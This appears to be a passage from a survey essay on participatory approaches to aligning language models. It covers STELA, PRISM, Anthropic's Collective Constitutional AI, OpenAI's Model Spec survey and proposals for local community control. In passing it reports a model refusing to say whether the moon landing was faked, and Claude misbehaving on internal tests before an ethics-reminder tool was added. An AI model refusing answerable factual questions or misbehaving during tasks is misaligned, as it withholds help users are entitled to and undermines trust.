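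Bergman and colleagues list three contributions: the method, the rules, and a comparison with three sets of rules from developers and experts. They don't list a model trained on the rules, so STELA is evidence about what people think but not about what happens when a developer acts on their views. It has still become a precedent for others, such as *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), which describes a test for health chatbots and cites STELA as an example of working directly with communities.

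### PRISM and the gap between principles and choices

STELA's participants read conversations that a model had written for them, whereas the 1,500 people who contributed to the PRISM dataset talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, call this participatory in the sense that it involves a wider range of people in producing the data that developers use for alignment.

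Participants from 75 countries of birth joined through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, in November and December 2023. Samples of about 300 people each from Britain and the United States roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and 33 smaller national studies covered other parts of the world. Everyone had to know English, and the full sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated. The work took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour.

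Participants first completed a survey in which they described their values, wrote instructions for an ideal AI system and rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. They then held six conversations: two on any subject, two on topics related to their values and two on topics that were controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, each in about 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the model they liked best. Kirk and colleagues collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

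Unlike InstructGPT's contractors, these raters had no instructions about what made an answer good. Kirk and colleagues also kept every rating separate and linked it to the rater's pseudonymous profile, so developers can combine the ratings in different ways or use them to fit a model to one person. Peter and Devlin single out PRISM because this design leaves room for people to go on disagreeing. But the participants had no say in how their ratings would be used, and PRISM's effect on any model depends on the developer who uses it.

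Nearly everyone in the survey wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, but many apparently didn't much mind whether a chatbot shared their values, which complicates alignment by participation. Average ratings for the first three qualities were between 86 and 89 out of 100. The importance of value alignment averaged only 54, with opinions spread widely on both sides.

People's stated priorities were also only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular answer. Kirk and colleagues caution that the choice of models or the design of the task may partly explain this. But WeBuildAI had found a similar gap between the rules some people wrote and the choices they made. If the gap is real, asking people for principles may produce a different model than asking the same people to rate answers.

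### A constitution by consensus

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public to suggest principles for an AI model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they turned these suggestions into a constitution and trained a model on it. They cite *Jury Learning*, *Power to the People?* and the studies by Delgado and Groves, so they knew the recent literature on participation, but they cite nothing on the Scandinavian projects or value-sensitive design. Their procedure draws more on democratic theory, from which they took the idea of combining a fair vote with statements that participants write themselves.

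A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but it could not match them by race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because earlier trials without this filter had attracted too much spam. They assumed the filter would not distort the sample badly, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But 42% had not, and people who know little about AI may still be affected by it.

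Participants voted through a version of Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, basing seven on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants could add their own statements after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per person.

The researchers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and abuse. They also removed demands that a constitution could not satisfy, such as that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no way to do. Removing such demands was sensible given the training method, but it limited the public to deciding how the chatbot should talk.

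Huang and colleagues then had to choose among the statements without letting a large group simply outvote a small one. Polis's method sorts participants into opinion groups by their voting patterns, and here it found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. For each statement $s$, the researchers estimated the probability that a member of each group $g$ would agree, and multiplied the results:

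$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and took the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723.

Suppose 95% of the larger group support a statement but only 40% of the smaller group do. About three-quarters of all participants support it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, so it fails. Even a statement with 80% support in both groups fails, because its score is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. If support is equal in both groups, it must be about 85% in each for the statement to pass.

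The filter comes close to giving the smaller group a veto, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) understates its effect by describing the process as a kind of majority rule. But the filter protects only groups that the clustering finds. If a tenth of each group rejects a principle for the same religious reason, the principle still scores 0.81 and passes.

The greater problem for pluralism is that the filter discards contested statements, although disagreement was the reason for wanting pluralism. It keeps principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", which hardly anyone would oppose. Huang and colleagues interpret the low polarisation in the votes as a sign of common ground, but concede that people who agree on a principle may disagree about applying it. For example, two people can both vote for respect but disagree about whether a chatbot should call someone's religion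 false. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they left the model to settle conflicts between principles.

### How the public's model behaved

The researchers merged overlapping statements and reworded each as an instruction for comparing two responses. They then trained two models that were identical except that one used the public's constitution and the other used Anthropic's. The two documents shared about half their concepts. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it described behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid.

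The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. When people compared the two models, there was no significant difference in helpfulness. They slightly preferred Anthropic's version for harmlessness, by a barely significant 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

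Huang and colleagues also tested both models' political opinions by asking them opinion-poll questions and comparing their answers with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. The public's model matched every group two to three percentage points less closely than the other model did. The researchers think this happened because it declined to give an opinion more often, as one would expect from a constitution that stresses impartiality. Members of the public had asked for a chatbot that kept out of politics, even though its answers turned out to be less like their own. This is evidence against using distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as the population would, as a proxy for what people want from a chatbot.

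The same model was more likely to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, it gave scientists' reasons for thinking the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

The models differed only in their constitutions, so the experiment is good evidence that changing the constitution changed their behaviour, but weaker evidence that the new model did what the public wanted. Huang and colleagues had no direct test of whether a model follows its principles, and two of them wrote the prompts for the informal comparison to bring out differences. In 2025, *C3AI* still listed adherence to particular principles as something nobody had investigated. The models also date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's models would behave with the same constitution.

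The instructions had told participants they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", and they did so for one experimental model. Huang and colleagues report no commitment by Anthropic to use the results in its products. According to Peter and Devlin, the company later adopted only one of the public's principles.

### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI paid outside teams to develop their own participatory methods through a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) reviewed many of the projects. In some, people voted or wrote comments on a website. In others, they deliberated in chat rooms or joined focus groups and interviews. Several teams used language models to run the discussions or summarise what people said. The projects usually produced a set of statements meant to represent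 the participants' views, often without explicit guidance on what a developer should do with them.

Suresh and colleagues judged how participatory such efforts were using Delgado and colleagues' four modes, which run from consultation to ownership. They classed ordinary RLHF as consultation. They put Collective Constitutional AI and the OpenAI projects one step higher, under inclusion, but noted that the stakes were low because nobody guaranteed that people's input would affect a model. Peter and Devlin rate Collective Constitutional AI lower, placing it with STELA and PRISM at the consultative end.

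Both classifications are defensible, because the projects involved participants in different parts of the process. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI wrote most of the statements they voted on, which is more than consultation usually allows, but they never discussed them with one another. Participants in STELA had long discussions but did not write the rules. Neither project let participants decide what the company would do with the results.

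Companies said even less about how they chose values in their ordinary work. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation for six model families from five companies, including OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers often didn't make clear who had chosen the models' aims, and they rarely explained which aim should take priority when two conflicted.

### What the newer projects kept

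A comparison with two of the older projects shows how much the conditions of participation had changed.

| | UTOPIA | UrbanSim | STELA | Collective Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | About 15 people, including graphic workers and researchers | Designers, with planners and residents as intended users | 44 people from four marginalised groups in the US | 1,002 US adults who already knew of generative AI |
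| For how long? | At least three years | No fixed period; users could add indicators later | About two hours each | About 38 votes each, online |
| On what question? | What tools newspaper workers need for page make-up and images | How to compare plans for land use and transport | Which chatbot replies are inappropriate | What rules a chatbot should follow |
| Who decided? | The project wrote the requirements; a supplier and employers decided what to build and buy | Designers chose the built-in values; elected officials chose the plan | Researchers wrote the rules, and experts reviewed them | Votes ranked the statements; researchers set the cut-off and wording |
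| Could participants refuse the system? | Unions could bargain over it, but employers had the last word | The method gave residents no procedure for refusing it | The question was not on the agenda | The question was not on the agenda |

The newer projects kept some good techniques. STELA's researchers gave people concrete examples to react to and sought out groups that technology had often harmed, as both value-sensitive design and design justice recommend. Huang and colleagues published their anonymised votes and the code they used to build the constitution, so anyone can replace the cut-off of 0.723 and see which principles remain, much as UrbanSim's users could add an indicator that the designers had left out.

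The alignment projects dropped nearly everything that had given Scandinavian workers a degree of control. UTOPIA's typographers belonged to a union that could take the project's requirements into bargaining, and they worked with the designers long enough to correct them. STELA's participants met once, under two-letter pseudonyms. Collective Constitutional AI identified participants only by random numbers. Anonymity protected participants' privacy but left them with no organisation through which to object if the researchers had misunderstood them.

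The repair workers at Örebro were able to demand a halt to ISA-KLAR and get one. A participant in Collective Constitutional AI who thought that Anthropic should not build the chatbot could have typed that into Polis, but the researchers would probably have removed it as irrelevant under the moderation rules, because they could not reword it as an instruction for choosing between two of the chatbot's responses.

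## The case that participation cannot scale, and local alternatives, 2024–2026

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI helped write rules for a chatbot, but they had no say in what Anthropic trained it on, where people would use it or whether it should exist. In 2024, Suresh and colleagues argued that better-run projects of this kind would have the same limit, because no affected community can have much power over a model intended for everyone. They argued that participation should therefore move closer to where people use such models. Other researchers have since proposed local schemes, and a few have built one.

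### The participatory ceiling

Suresh and colleagues rated each participation method using Delgado's modes, which range from consultation through inclusion and collaboration to ownership. A method could get different ratings for its purpose, its participants, its form and what people could change.

RLHF never got beyond consultation. Public rule-writing reached inclusion in its purpose and in who took part, because developers at least want to reflect the values of some wider public. But it stayed at consultation in its form and in what participants could change, because they contribute briefly and have no guarantee of an effect.

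In red teaming, outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses, and the developers decide what to fix. OpenAI invited experts to join a red-teaming network in September 2023. Experts who spend weeks with a model and discuss it with its developers do more than answer a survey, so Suresh and colleagues place this work between consultation and inclusion.

Projects about one field or group came closest to sharing power. Researchers have asked people in maternal health, artists, disabled people and queer communities which risks matter to them, and most of these projects reached the level of inclusion. The UbuntuAI proposal went a little further, with African artists who would jointly build a dataset of their work, license it and receive payments. Suresh and colleagues thought this touched on collaboration, though it was still exploratory.

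They call the limit that most methods run into the "participatory ceiling" and give two causes. The first is that developers have little reason to share control. Companies build most of the largest models, and they exist to protect their shareholders' interests. They have insisted that they aren't liable for what other people do with their products, so they have less reason to work with the people those products might harm. A community advisory board could also expose a company to criticism or attract regulators. A company may still ask for people's views, but it will decide which views count. For example, when Anthropic's researchers filtered the public's principles, they dropped the contested question of whether a model should put individual or collective good first.

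The second cause is that participation needs a context, which a universal model lacks. Suresh and colleagues imagine a developer asking a high-school teacher whether it is more important for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. She can answer, but she has to guess which situations the question is about. If a school asked her about a tutoring tool for her own classroom, she could draw on what she knows about her pupils. Suresh and colleagues cite experiments in which people thought differently about an AI system when given a realistic task rather than an abstract substitute. They add that open-ended speculation about technology can frustrate people from underserved communities, who have more immediate problems with it.

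### Could the ceiling move?

Suresh and colleagues write that developers "currently" lack incentives to share control. Public ownership is one way to change those incentives. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025) recommends public investment in computing power and open-source development, so that at least one fully open model stays close to the frontier. Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, in *Policy 101*, present public models as a counterbalance to the concentration of AI in a few companies. A public developer would have no shareholders to protect, and a legislature could order it to explain what it did with people's input.

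But the State Railways, which brought ISA-KLAR to Örebro, was a public employer, and its managers kept the repair workers out of every important decision until the union demanded a halt. Private employers in Norway gave shop stewards information about computer systems because a national agreement required them to. These cases turned on whether anyone could compel the owner to share control, which public ownership doesn't guarantee. They do show that the first cause is contingent, since laws and contracts can give developers the incentive they lack.

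Suresh and colleagues have a deeper worry about centralisation. Everyone who wants to change a model has to go through its developer, whether that is a company, a university, a government or an open-source project. Changing the owner can't solve this, because a community that owned a shared model would be making decisions for everyone else who uses it. A hospital can reasonably give its nurses a veto over their own rota software, because the software mainly governs their work. If the same nurses had a veto over a model with a billion users, they would be deciding for a billion people who have nothing to do with the hospital.

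A community that can't get the model it wants could still have a share of control over the model it uses, as each citizen has in a national election. Suresh and colleagues make a good case that communities now lack even that, but they don't show that a model's users as a whole could never have power over it.

Concrete scenarios would remove part of the second cause. STELA's participants reacted to sample conversations, and a developer could similarly show the teacher a transcript of a tutoring session and ask what the model should have done. She would no longer have to guess at the situation, but the developer would still have to guess which other situations her answer applies to. She may want the model to withhold the solution to an equation until the pupil has tried it, while an engineer checking the load on a bridge needs the solution at once.

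The developer could write one rule for classrooms and another for engineering offices, with different people advising on each. This is possible in principle, but the range of uses is open-ended, and so is the number of consultations needed. Suresh and colleagues call the task "intractable", which is fair if developers have to cover every use, but they could cover just the most common and most dangerous ones.

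*Participatory AI* (2025) raises a different objection, that some participatory research has scaled. Masakhane is a good example, but it grew by adding languages. Igbo speakers could judge Igbo translations without having to agree with Luo speakers, and nobody had to approve one system for the whole continent. Suresh and colleagues want something similar for general-purpose models.

### Foundation, subfloor and surface

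They illustrate their alternative with software, already used in clinics, that transcribes medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. The software may mishear an unfamiliar accent, repeat a stereotype about a group of patients or get a medical detail wrong. The base model's developer knows little about how dialect, ethnicity and medical history interact in a particular clinic. The clinic knows more but may have too few recordings of less common dialects to test the software properly, and if every clinic ran its own tests, they would duplicate one another's work.

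Suresh and colleagues therefore divide the system into three layers. The foundation is the general-purpose model, which remains its developer's responsibility. The subfloor contains what one field can share, such as data, fine-tuned models, audits and rules. Nonprofits, local governments, unions or advocacy groups would own most of this layer. The surface is an individual tool used in a particular place.

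For medical transcription, patients' organisations would build the subfloor. One in a mainly Black community might collect recordings of African American Language, with Black midwives helping to decide what to record and which errors in maternity care to look for. Another, representing Asian American immigrants, might contribute recordings of other accents and warn about risks in mental health care. The organisations would fine-tune one speech model on the pooled recordings and audit it for both sets of risks. A clinic could then start from the audited model and add tests for its own patients.

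The clinic's staff and patients would first decide whether they wanted the tool. Participants never had that choice in the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. Under this plan, individual patients could also keep the software out of the examination room, and patients and doctors could check a summary before it entered the record. The right to refuse the software is worth less if refusing leaves patients worse off. For example, if a clinic shortens its appointments because software now writes the notes, patients who refuse it have less time with their doctor, who still has to type them.

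Institutions sometimes refuse to deploy chatbots. Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) report in *Editorial Alignment* that the Norwegian encyclopedia Store Norske Leksikon experimented with its own chatbot but decided not to launch it, because current models "hallucinate too much" for an institution that is responsible for what they write.

The medical case and the other two that Suresh and colleagues describe are hypothetical, although the researchers discussed each with an expert in the field. The cases also differ in how much power they would give people. For banks that use language models to detect fraud, Suresh and colleagues suggest hotlines for customers whose payments were wrongly declined, along with spot checks by people from high-risk groups. Working groups would turn the reports into guidance, perhaps under the council that sets security standards for the card industry. Customers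 could give early warning of problems, but the firms' own lawyers and product teams would decide how to respond, which is close to the consultation that the layers were supposed to improve on.

Suresh and colleagues leave several problems unresolved. A subfloor that covers something very broad, such as the whole English language, could become another central authority. If a chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves, it is unclear whether to blame the base model's developer, the subfloor's owners or whoever offered the chatbot. Running these systems would also take more time from people who already have little.

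### How local should control be?

Peter and Devlin agree that participation needs a context and argue that the context should also determine who gets control. They want to decentralise alignment by moving decisions about a model's values away from the companies that now make them. They draw on Michel Foucault, who held that power and knowledge reinforce each other. A company rich enough to train a powerful model can choose which views the model repeats, and those views come to seem normal, which strengthens the company's position. They work out what decentralising would involve for two imaginary products.

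One proposal is a chatbot that helps people decide how to vote. Voters already ask commercial chatbots for this help, which gives private firms, often foreign ones, some of the influence over public information that parties and democratic institutions used to have. Peter and Devlin suggest that democratic institutions or civil-society groups build their own chatbots. The system would retrieve passages from approved sources and summarise them, which would limit what it can make up. It would be Overton-pluralistic, setting out the range of reasonable positions, and it could weight them by the parties' agreement. Peter and Devlin think RLHF's tendency to narrow a model's answers could be an advantage here, because two voters who ask the same question should get the same account.

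In Peter and Devlin's proposal, parties, independent monitors and citizens with different levels of political knowledge would all help design the chatbot, but they would not control it. If every party ran its own chatbot, voters might hear only from their own side, so a central body would have to settle disagreements that the participants couldn't. This is decentralised only by comparison with a global company. It does answer a question that Sorensen and colleagues left open, which is who decides which views are reasonable. But under this arrangement, a position that no party holds could disappear from view.

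Their other product is a video game whose characters converse through a language model. Here Peter and Devlin want each community to control how the game portrays it, and they propose a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A model's behaviour depends on large grids of numbers, called weight matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix $W$ as it is and adds a correction made from two much thinner matrices:

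$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, the correction contains only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many, so a community could afford to train and store one. The community would license the correction to game studios and could withdraw the licence if a storyline turned out to be insulting. Members who disliked the result could train another. Peter and Devlin give the example of a group of "bankers for Bitcoin" that breaks away from the bankers.

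The communities don't need to agree with one another, because one group's portrayal doesn't bind the others. A group that favours violence against outsiders could also train a character, so Peter and Devlin accept that studios may have to moderate the results. They also accept that many communities lack the money and skill to train anything. They haven't tested either product, and they call for experiments to find out how much power would stay with the original developers.

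Mayer (2025), in *Infrastructuring Contestability*, proposes "community-defined AI value pluralism", which would let people combine the values of several communities. Online communities would write "value profiles" that software can read, and users would switch them on and off. Someone might use a profile for scientific discussion in a news feed and a family-friendly one in a group chat. A profile could require that cancelling a subscription take no more steps than signing up. The software would follow published procedures to resolve conflicts between profiles, and every profile would have to stay within fixed limits drawn from human rights, law and widely shared ethical norms.

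This is steerable pluralism in which communities write the perspectives, and it suits cases where the user is also the person affected. It works less well for Mayer's example of predictive policing, where a police department would have to publish its priorities, perhaps with a weight of 10 for violent crime and 1 for minor offences. Residents could criticise the weights but not switch them off. Another problem is that the fixed limits apply to everybody. Mayer wants a broad democratic process to set them, modelled on Collective Constitutional AI, so his scheme still needs participation on the universal scale that Suresh and colleagues think can't work. The scheme is only a proposal, and Mayer warns that communities could harden into separate camps, that well-funded groups could dominate and that users could tire of managing profiles.

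### Editors at work on a chatbot

Enni and colleagues used a local approach with a Nordic online encyclopedia that wanted a chatbot based on its articles. Editors can't review answers that a model writes on demand, so the researchers asked them to help write a standard for the model to follow. The researchers call this "editorial alignment".

Four senior editors attended the first workshop, in late 2025. They worried about outdated articles and a formal tone that put off young readers, but they couldn't turn their sense of the right style into instructions. The second workshop, in spring 2026, also had four editors, three of them from the first group. The researchers gave them 20 real questions and answers from a prototype, and each editor corrected three in advance, as if they were ordinary copy. One user had asked about train departures, and the prototype had described the history and geography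 of the stations before explaining that an encyclopedia's chatbot was the wrong place to ask. The editors wanted the conclusion first. Another answer, about a form of neurodivergence, was accurate but left out context that might have countered prejudice.

The researchers then showed the editors four answers in styles they expected them to dislike, including one written like a social media post, with emojis. The editors reacted strongly and came up with rules that neither the first workshop nor the corrections had produced, such as never addressing readers directly. The finished standard had five values and twelve rules. The team then replaced the chatbot's conversational style with an impersonal one that opens with a summary and puts the details below. It did this mainly by changing the model's instructions and constraining its output, without retraining it.

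Five people filled the eight places at the two workshops, which is too small a sample to show much about editors in general, and nobody has shown that readers prefer the new answers. But the sequence supports what Suresh and colleagues say about context. The same kind of people, at the same institution, gave vague answers to a general question and usable ones when they had particular texts to correct.

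Moving to a local institution did not solve the problem of control, however. The encyclopedia's managers own the project and can override the standard without asking the editors. They also care more than the editors about reaching young and less educated readers, so the two groups may well conflict. Enni and colleagues conclude that the editors had influence but not power. They recommend making the editors co-owners and requiring a formal editorial process before anyone overrides the standard. Readers had no part in writing the standard, and Enni and colleagues compare this with the early Scandinavian projects, which also concentrated on the workers.

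### Constitutions for chatbots that people hardly used

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which had worked with Anthropic on the public constitution, later offered the method to small groups. CIP's *Community Models* describes trials with Sri Lankan technology journalists, Nigerian social media influencers and an organisation for people returning from long prison sentences. Each group voted on principles in Polis, using the same kind of consensus across opinion groups as the public constitution. A model then compared every draft answer with the group's constitution and revised the answer before replying.

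In their constitution, the former prisoners pointed out that the usual advice to talk to a therapist may put a person on parole at risk, because therapists who work for a parole department can pass on what their clients tell them. Outside experts would probably have missed this. The group wanted the model to recommend speaking to a lawyer before speaking to a parole officer.

All three groups finished their constitutions and got working chatbots, but their members didn't use them much. CIP gives no figures, but it has little reason to invent a disappointing result about its own project. Its first explanation is that people agreed easily on values such as fairness before they had worked out what existing chatbots did wrong. Its second is that each member used a chatbot alone, so anyone who wanted different behaviour could ask an ordinary chatbot for it.

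CIP now thinks collective rule-writing belongs in systems that individuals can't adjust for themselves, such as a hospital's triage software or a school district's AI tutors. This also fits the justice argument better, because a patient in an emergency department can't opt out of the triage system the way a person on parole can close a chatbot.

### Civic AI

At Oxford, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green launched the most ambitious local programme (RadicalxChange, *Civic AI Launches at Oxford*, March 2026). Their *6-Pack of Care* proposes many small AI systems that a community can "own, inspect, correct, and switch off". They call such a system a Kami, after the spirits in Japanese tradition that each belong to one river or forest and do not seek to rule others. They draw their ethics from Joan Tronto and other philosophers of care, who start from people's needs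 and relationships instead of general rules.

In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a talk at DeepMind, Tang describes a Kami as an AI system that runs on an ordinary laptop and whose memory and sources stay with the people it serves. They can replace its language model, so they don't depend on any one provider, and they retire the Kami when it is no longer needed. Tang also calls for limits on its resources and a new democratic decision before anyone widens its task.

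Tang and Green's main policy success was an online deliberation in Taiwan, held after fake investment advertisements spread there. The government sent 200,000 text messages inviting people to take part, and 447 citizens, chosen to match the population, deliberated in 44 groups. AI tools transcribed and summarised the discussions. According to Tang (2026), 85% of participants endorsed the main proposals, and advertisements impersonating real people fell by 94% within a year.

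The fall followed new legislation that made platforms share liability for scams and verify who was paying for advertisements. So the case is evidence that public deliberation can be effective when a legislature acts on it, but it is little evidence of whether a neighbourhood can govern its own AI. The benefit may also have come partly from shifting harm to other countries. In its answers to common objections, Civic AI cites a Reuters investigation which found that Meta had redirected scam advertisements to nearby places without the same rules.

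Smaller projects are closer to the Kami idea. Boston University's *A hyperlocal large language model (LLM) for community for community knowledge* (2026) describes a chatbot built with residents of a neighbourhood in Dorchester. The chatbot draws on records of emergency calls, requests for city services and hours of community meetings. One of the project's leaders, Chris Le Dantec, objected in 2009 to designers starting from a list of values. Brookline Interactive Group, a community media station in nearby Brookline, makes open-source AI tools that keep their data in the community, and offers them to similar stations.

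*Voices in the Loop* (2026) maps 131 participatory AI projects and classes 39 as community-led, the largest category, and only three as co-governance. It records people helping to define the problem in 85 projects but helping with design in only 24. The map covers only documented projects, so the proportions may not hold more widely, but they suggest that communities find it easier to start their own projects than to share control of someone else's system. Tang and Green caution that local scope is "a design choice, not proof of community control".

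### What the developer still controls

These schemes mostly build on a model that somebody else trained. In the LoRA formula, the community supplies $BA$ and the developer supplies $W$. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that a fine-tuned model inherits the base model's limitations, including its biases. Enni and colleagues make a similar point about commercial models, which reach the encyclopedia already aligned with their developers' values. The editors could stop the chatbot from addressing readers directly because they noticed it doing so, but they would have more trouble catching a slant that ran through every answer and that they shared.

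The developer also makes decisions that no local layer can override. It chooses the training data, limits what a hosted model will discuss and can withdraw the model. Suresh and colleagues compare the developer to Apple, which can remove an app that breaks its store's rules. If a developer made its model avoid questions about parole, the former prisoners' constitution would not make the model answer them.

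The decision to release a model matters even to people who never use one. Patients' organisations could run an excellent subfloor for medical transcription and still have no say in whether the same base model was safe to release when fraudsters could use it too. Tang and Green accept this, presenting Civic AI as a complement to work on frontier models, and don't claim that it solves the problem of controlling them.

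Defenders of local control can reply that some developers publish their models' weights. A community that downloads the weights can keep a version it has tested, retrain it and remove limits it considers mistaken, and the developer can't undo those changes. This gives the community more control over limits and withdrawal but no say over the original training, though it can compare several open models and choose the one it objects to least. Suresh and colleagues add that few institutions can afford to run the largest models. A Kami on a laptop avoids that expense by using a smaller model, which may be good enough for a neighbourhood's records.

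Open weights can also harm people outside the community. Carnegie Endowment (2024) weighs hopes that they will reduce market concentration against warnings that they help malicious users and make misuse harder to stop. The freedom that lets a community remove a bad limit also lets scammers remove safeguards. The developer alone decides whether to publish the weights, so communities that rely on them depend on a decision they had no part in.

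*The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) recommends portability for users of hosted models, who should be able to take their accumulated history to another provider, as they can take a phone number to another carrier. "A person who can leave is a citizen", the essay argues. But leaving puts pressure on a developer only if another one offers something better, and it doesn't help people affected by someone else's use of the model.

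Collective bargaining goes further because it could affect the base model itself. A journalist who objects to a company training on her articles can rarely afford to sue, but Suresh and colleagues suggest that a union such as the NewsGuild, which represents American media workers, could pool its members' work, keep the collection up to date and license it to developers. The union could also demand that developers remove unlicensed articles from existing datasets. The licensed text could sit in a separate store that the model retrieves from when it answers, so that writers could later withdraw their work. Civic AI would extend the idea to "data coalitions", in which bodies such as neighbourhood associations and tribal councils decide which local knowledge a model may use and at what price.

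This is the closest of these proposals to what the Norwegian metalworkers did, because it relies on an existing organisation that can withhold something the other side wants. But a licence may pay journalists without giving them any say in how the model presents the news. A writers' union would have to bargain separately for the information and the chance to be heard that the metalworkers won. People without valuable data or a union would have nothing to bargain with.

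They might benefit from the bargaining power of large customers. Suresh and colleagues expect a developer to find it harder to ignore subfloors that together represent much of an industry, and Civic AI recommends that governments buy only systems that outsiders can audit. A national health service could require an audit of the base model, or advance notice of changes to it, in its contract. The threat to buy elsewhere works only while the hospitals can still switch suppliers, so they would need to make these demands before their records and routines depend on one model.

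## Whether public input gives people power over frontier models, 2025–2026

People who have no union and no large contract to bargain with depend on the developer's willingness to share decisions. Two leading developers say they shouldn't decide alone. Huang and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic, wrote of a growing consensus that developers should not be the "sole deciders" of how language models behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) opens by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone.

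Participation gives people power over a model only if they can get a result that the company would not have chosen anyway. Outsiders rarely know what a company would have done without the public's advice, so the most informative cases are those in which the public and the company disagreed.

### What became of the public constitution

Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for its chatbot, according to its *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). One of their rules reached the chatbot. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added a principle from the exercise that encourages respect for disability rights. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) also count one clause in a deployed model, and Peter and Devlin found only one.

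The change was real, and disabled users may have benefited from it. But Anthropic chose which principle to adopt, and few companies would object to this one, so its adoption is not evidence that the public could have gotten something Anthropic opposed.

Anthropic has since replaced the list that contained the principle. The constitution of January 2026 explains the company's reasoning at length, because Anthropic came to believe that a model needs to understand why it should behave as asked. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, credit several Claude models as co-authors and thank external reviewers. Willison (2026) counted fifteen reviewers, including a Catholic priest and a Catholic bishop. Anthropic's announcement mentions no public vote or survey. Judging by the published record, Claude had a clearer role in writing the document than Claude's users did.

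Anthropic may need to change the constitution quickly, but that doesn't explain why it couldn't consult the public again before each revision. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is too early to make the document difficult to amend. That is a good reason not to bind the company for years to a vote held in 2023.

In 2026 Anthropic heard from about eighty times as many people as in the constitution exercise, but they did not vote on rules. In interviews, it asked Claude users how they used AI, what they hoped it would make possible and what they feared. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) puts the total at 81,000 users in 159 countries, many of whom wanted more time for life outside work. The company says in *Societal Impacts* that it uses such research to change Claude's behaviour.

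In May 2026, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* described talks with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hoped the talks "might inform" the constitution, among other things. In one session, participants kept returning to the idea of a mentor as an external conscience, so Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several internal tests, although the researchers don't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause in the task. The participants had influence because Anthropic found their idea useful, which supports the knowledge argument more than the power argument.

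### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI went further in one respect by asking the public about behaviour governed by rules already in force. In 2025 it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language. Mitchell Gordon of *Jury Learning* was one of the project's four core contributors.

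Each participant reviewed between five and twenty prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four answers to each, explained the ranking and wrote criteria for judging the answers. The participants didn't read the Model Spec itself, but a reasoning model used it to rank the same answers, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time. OpenAI had trained this model on data about human preferences, which may have raised the figure. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

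OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into amendments. In the automated version, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported the changes. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as participants' concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants.

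The company then reviewed the proposals internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI consultancy's summary of the project, gives the wording of one adopted change. The Model Spec had allowed "general" persuasive political content. The new text allows such content for a broad audience even if it concerns a particular politician or party, but still forbids exploiting the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them.

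OpenAI did not adopt two popular proposals. A large share of participants wanted the model to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already intended to allow this, but said it needed more research and product work first. Many participants wanted more tailored political content, which OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale political targeting of individuals.

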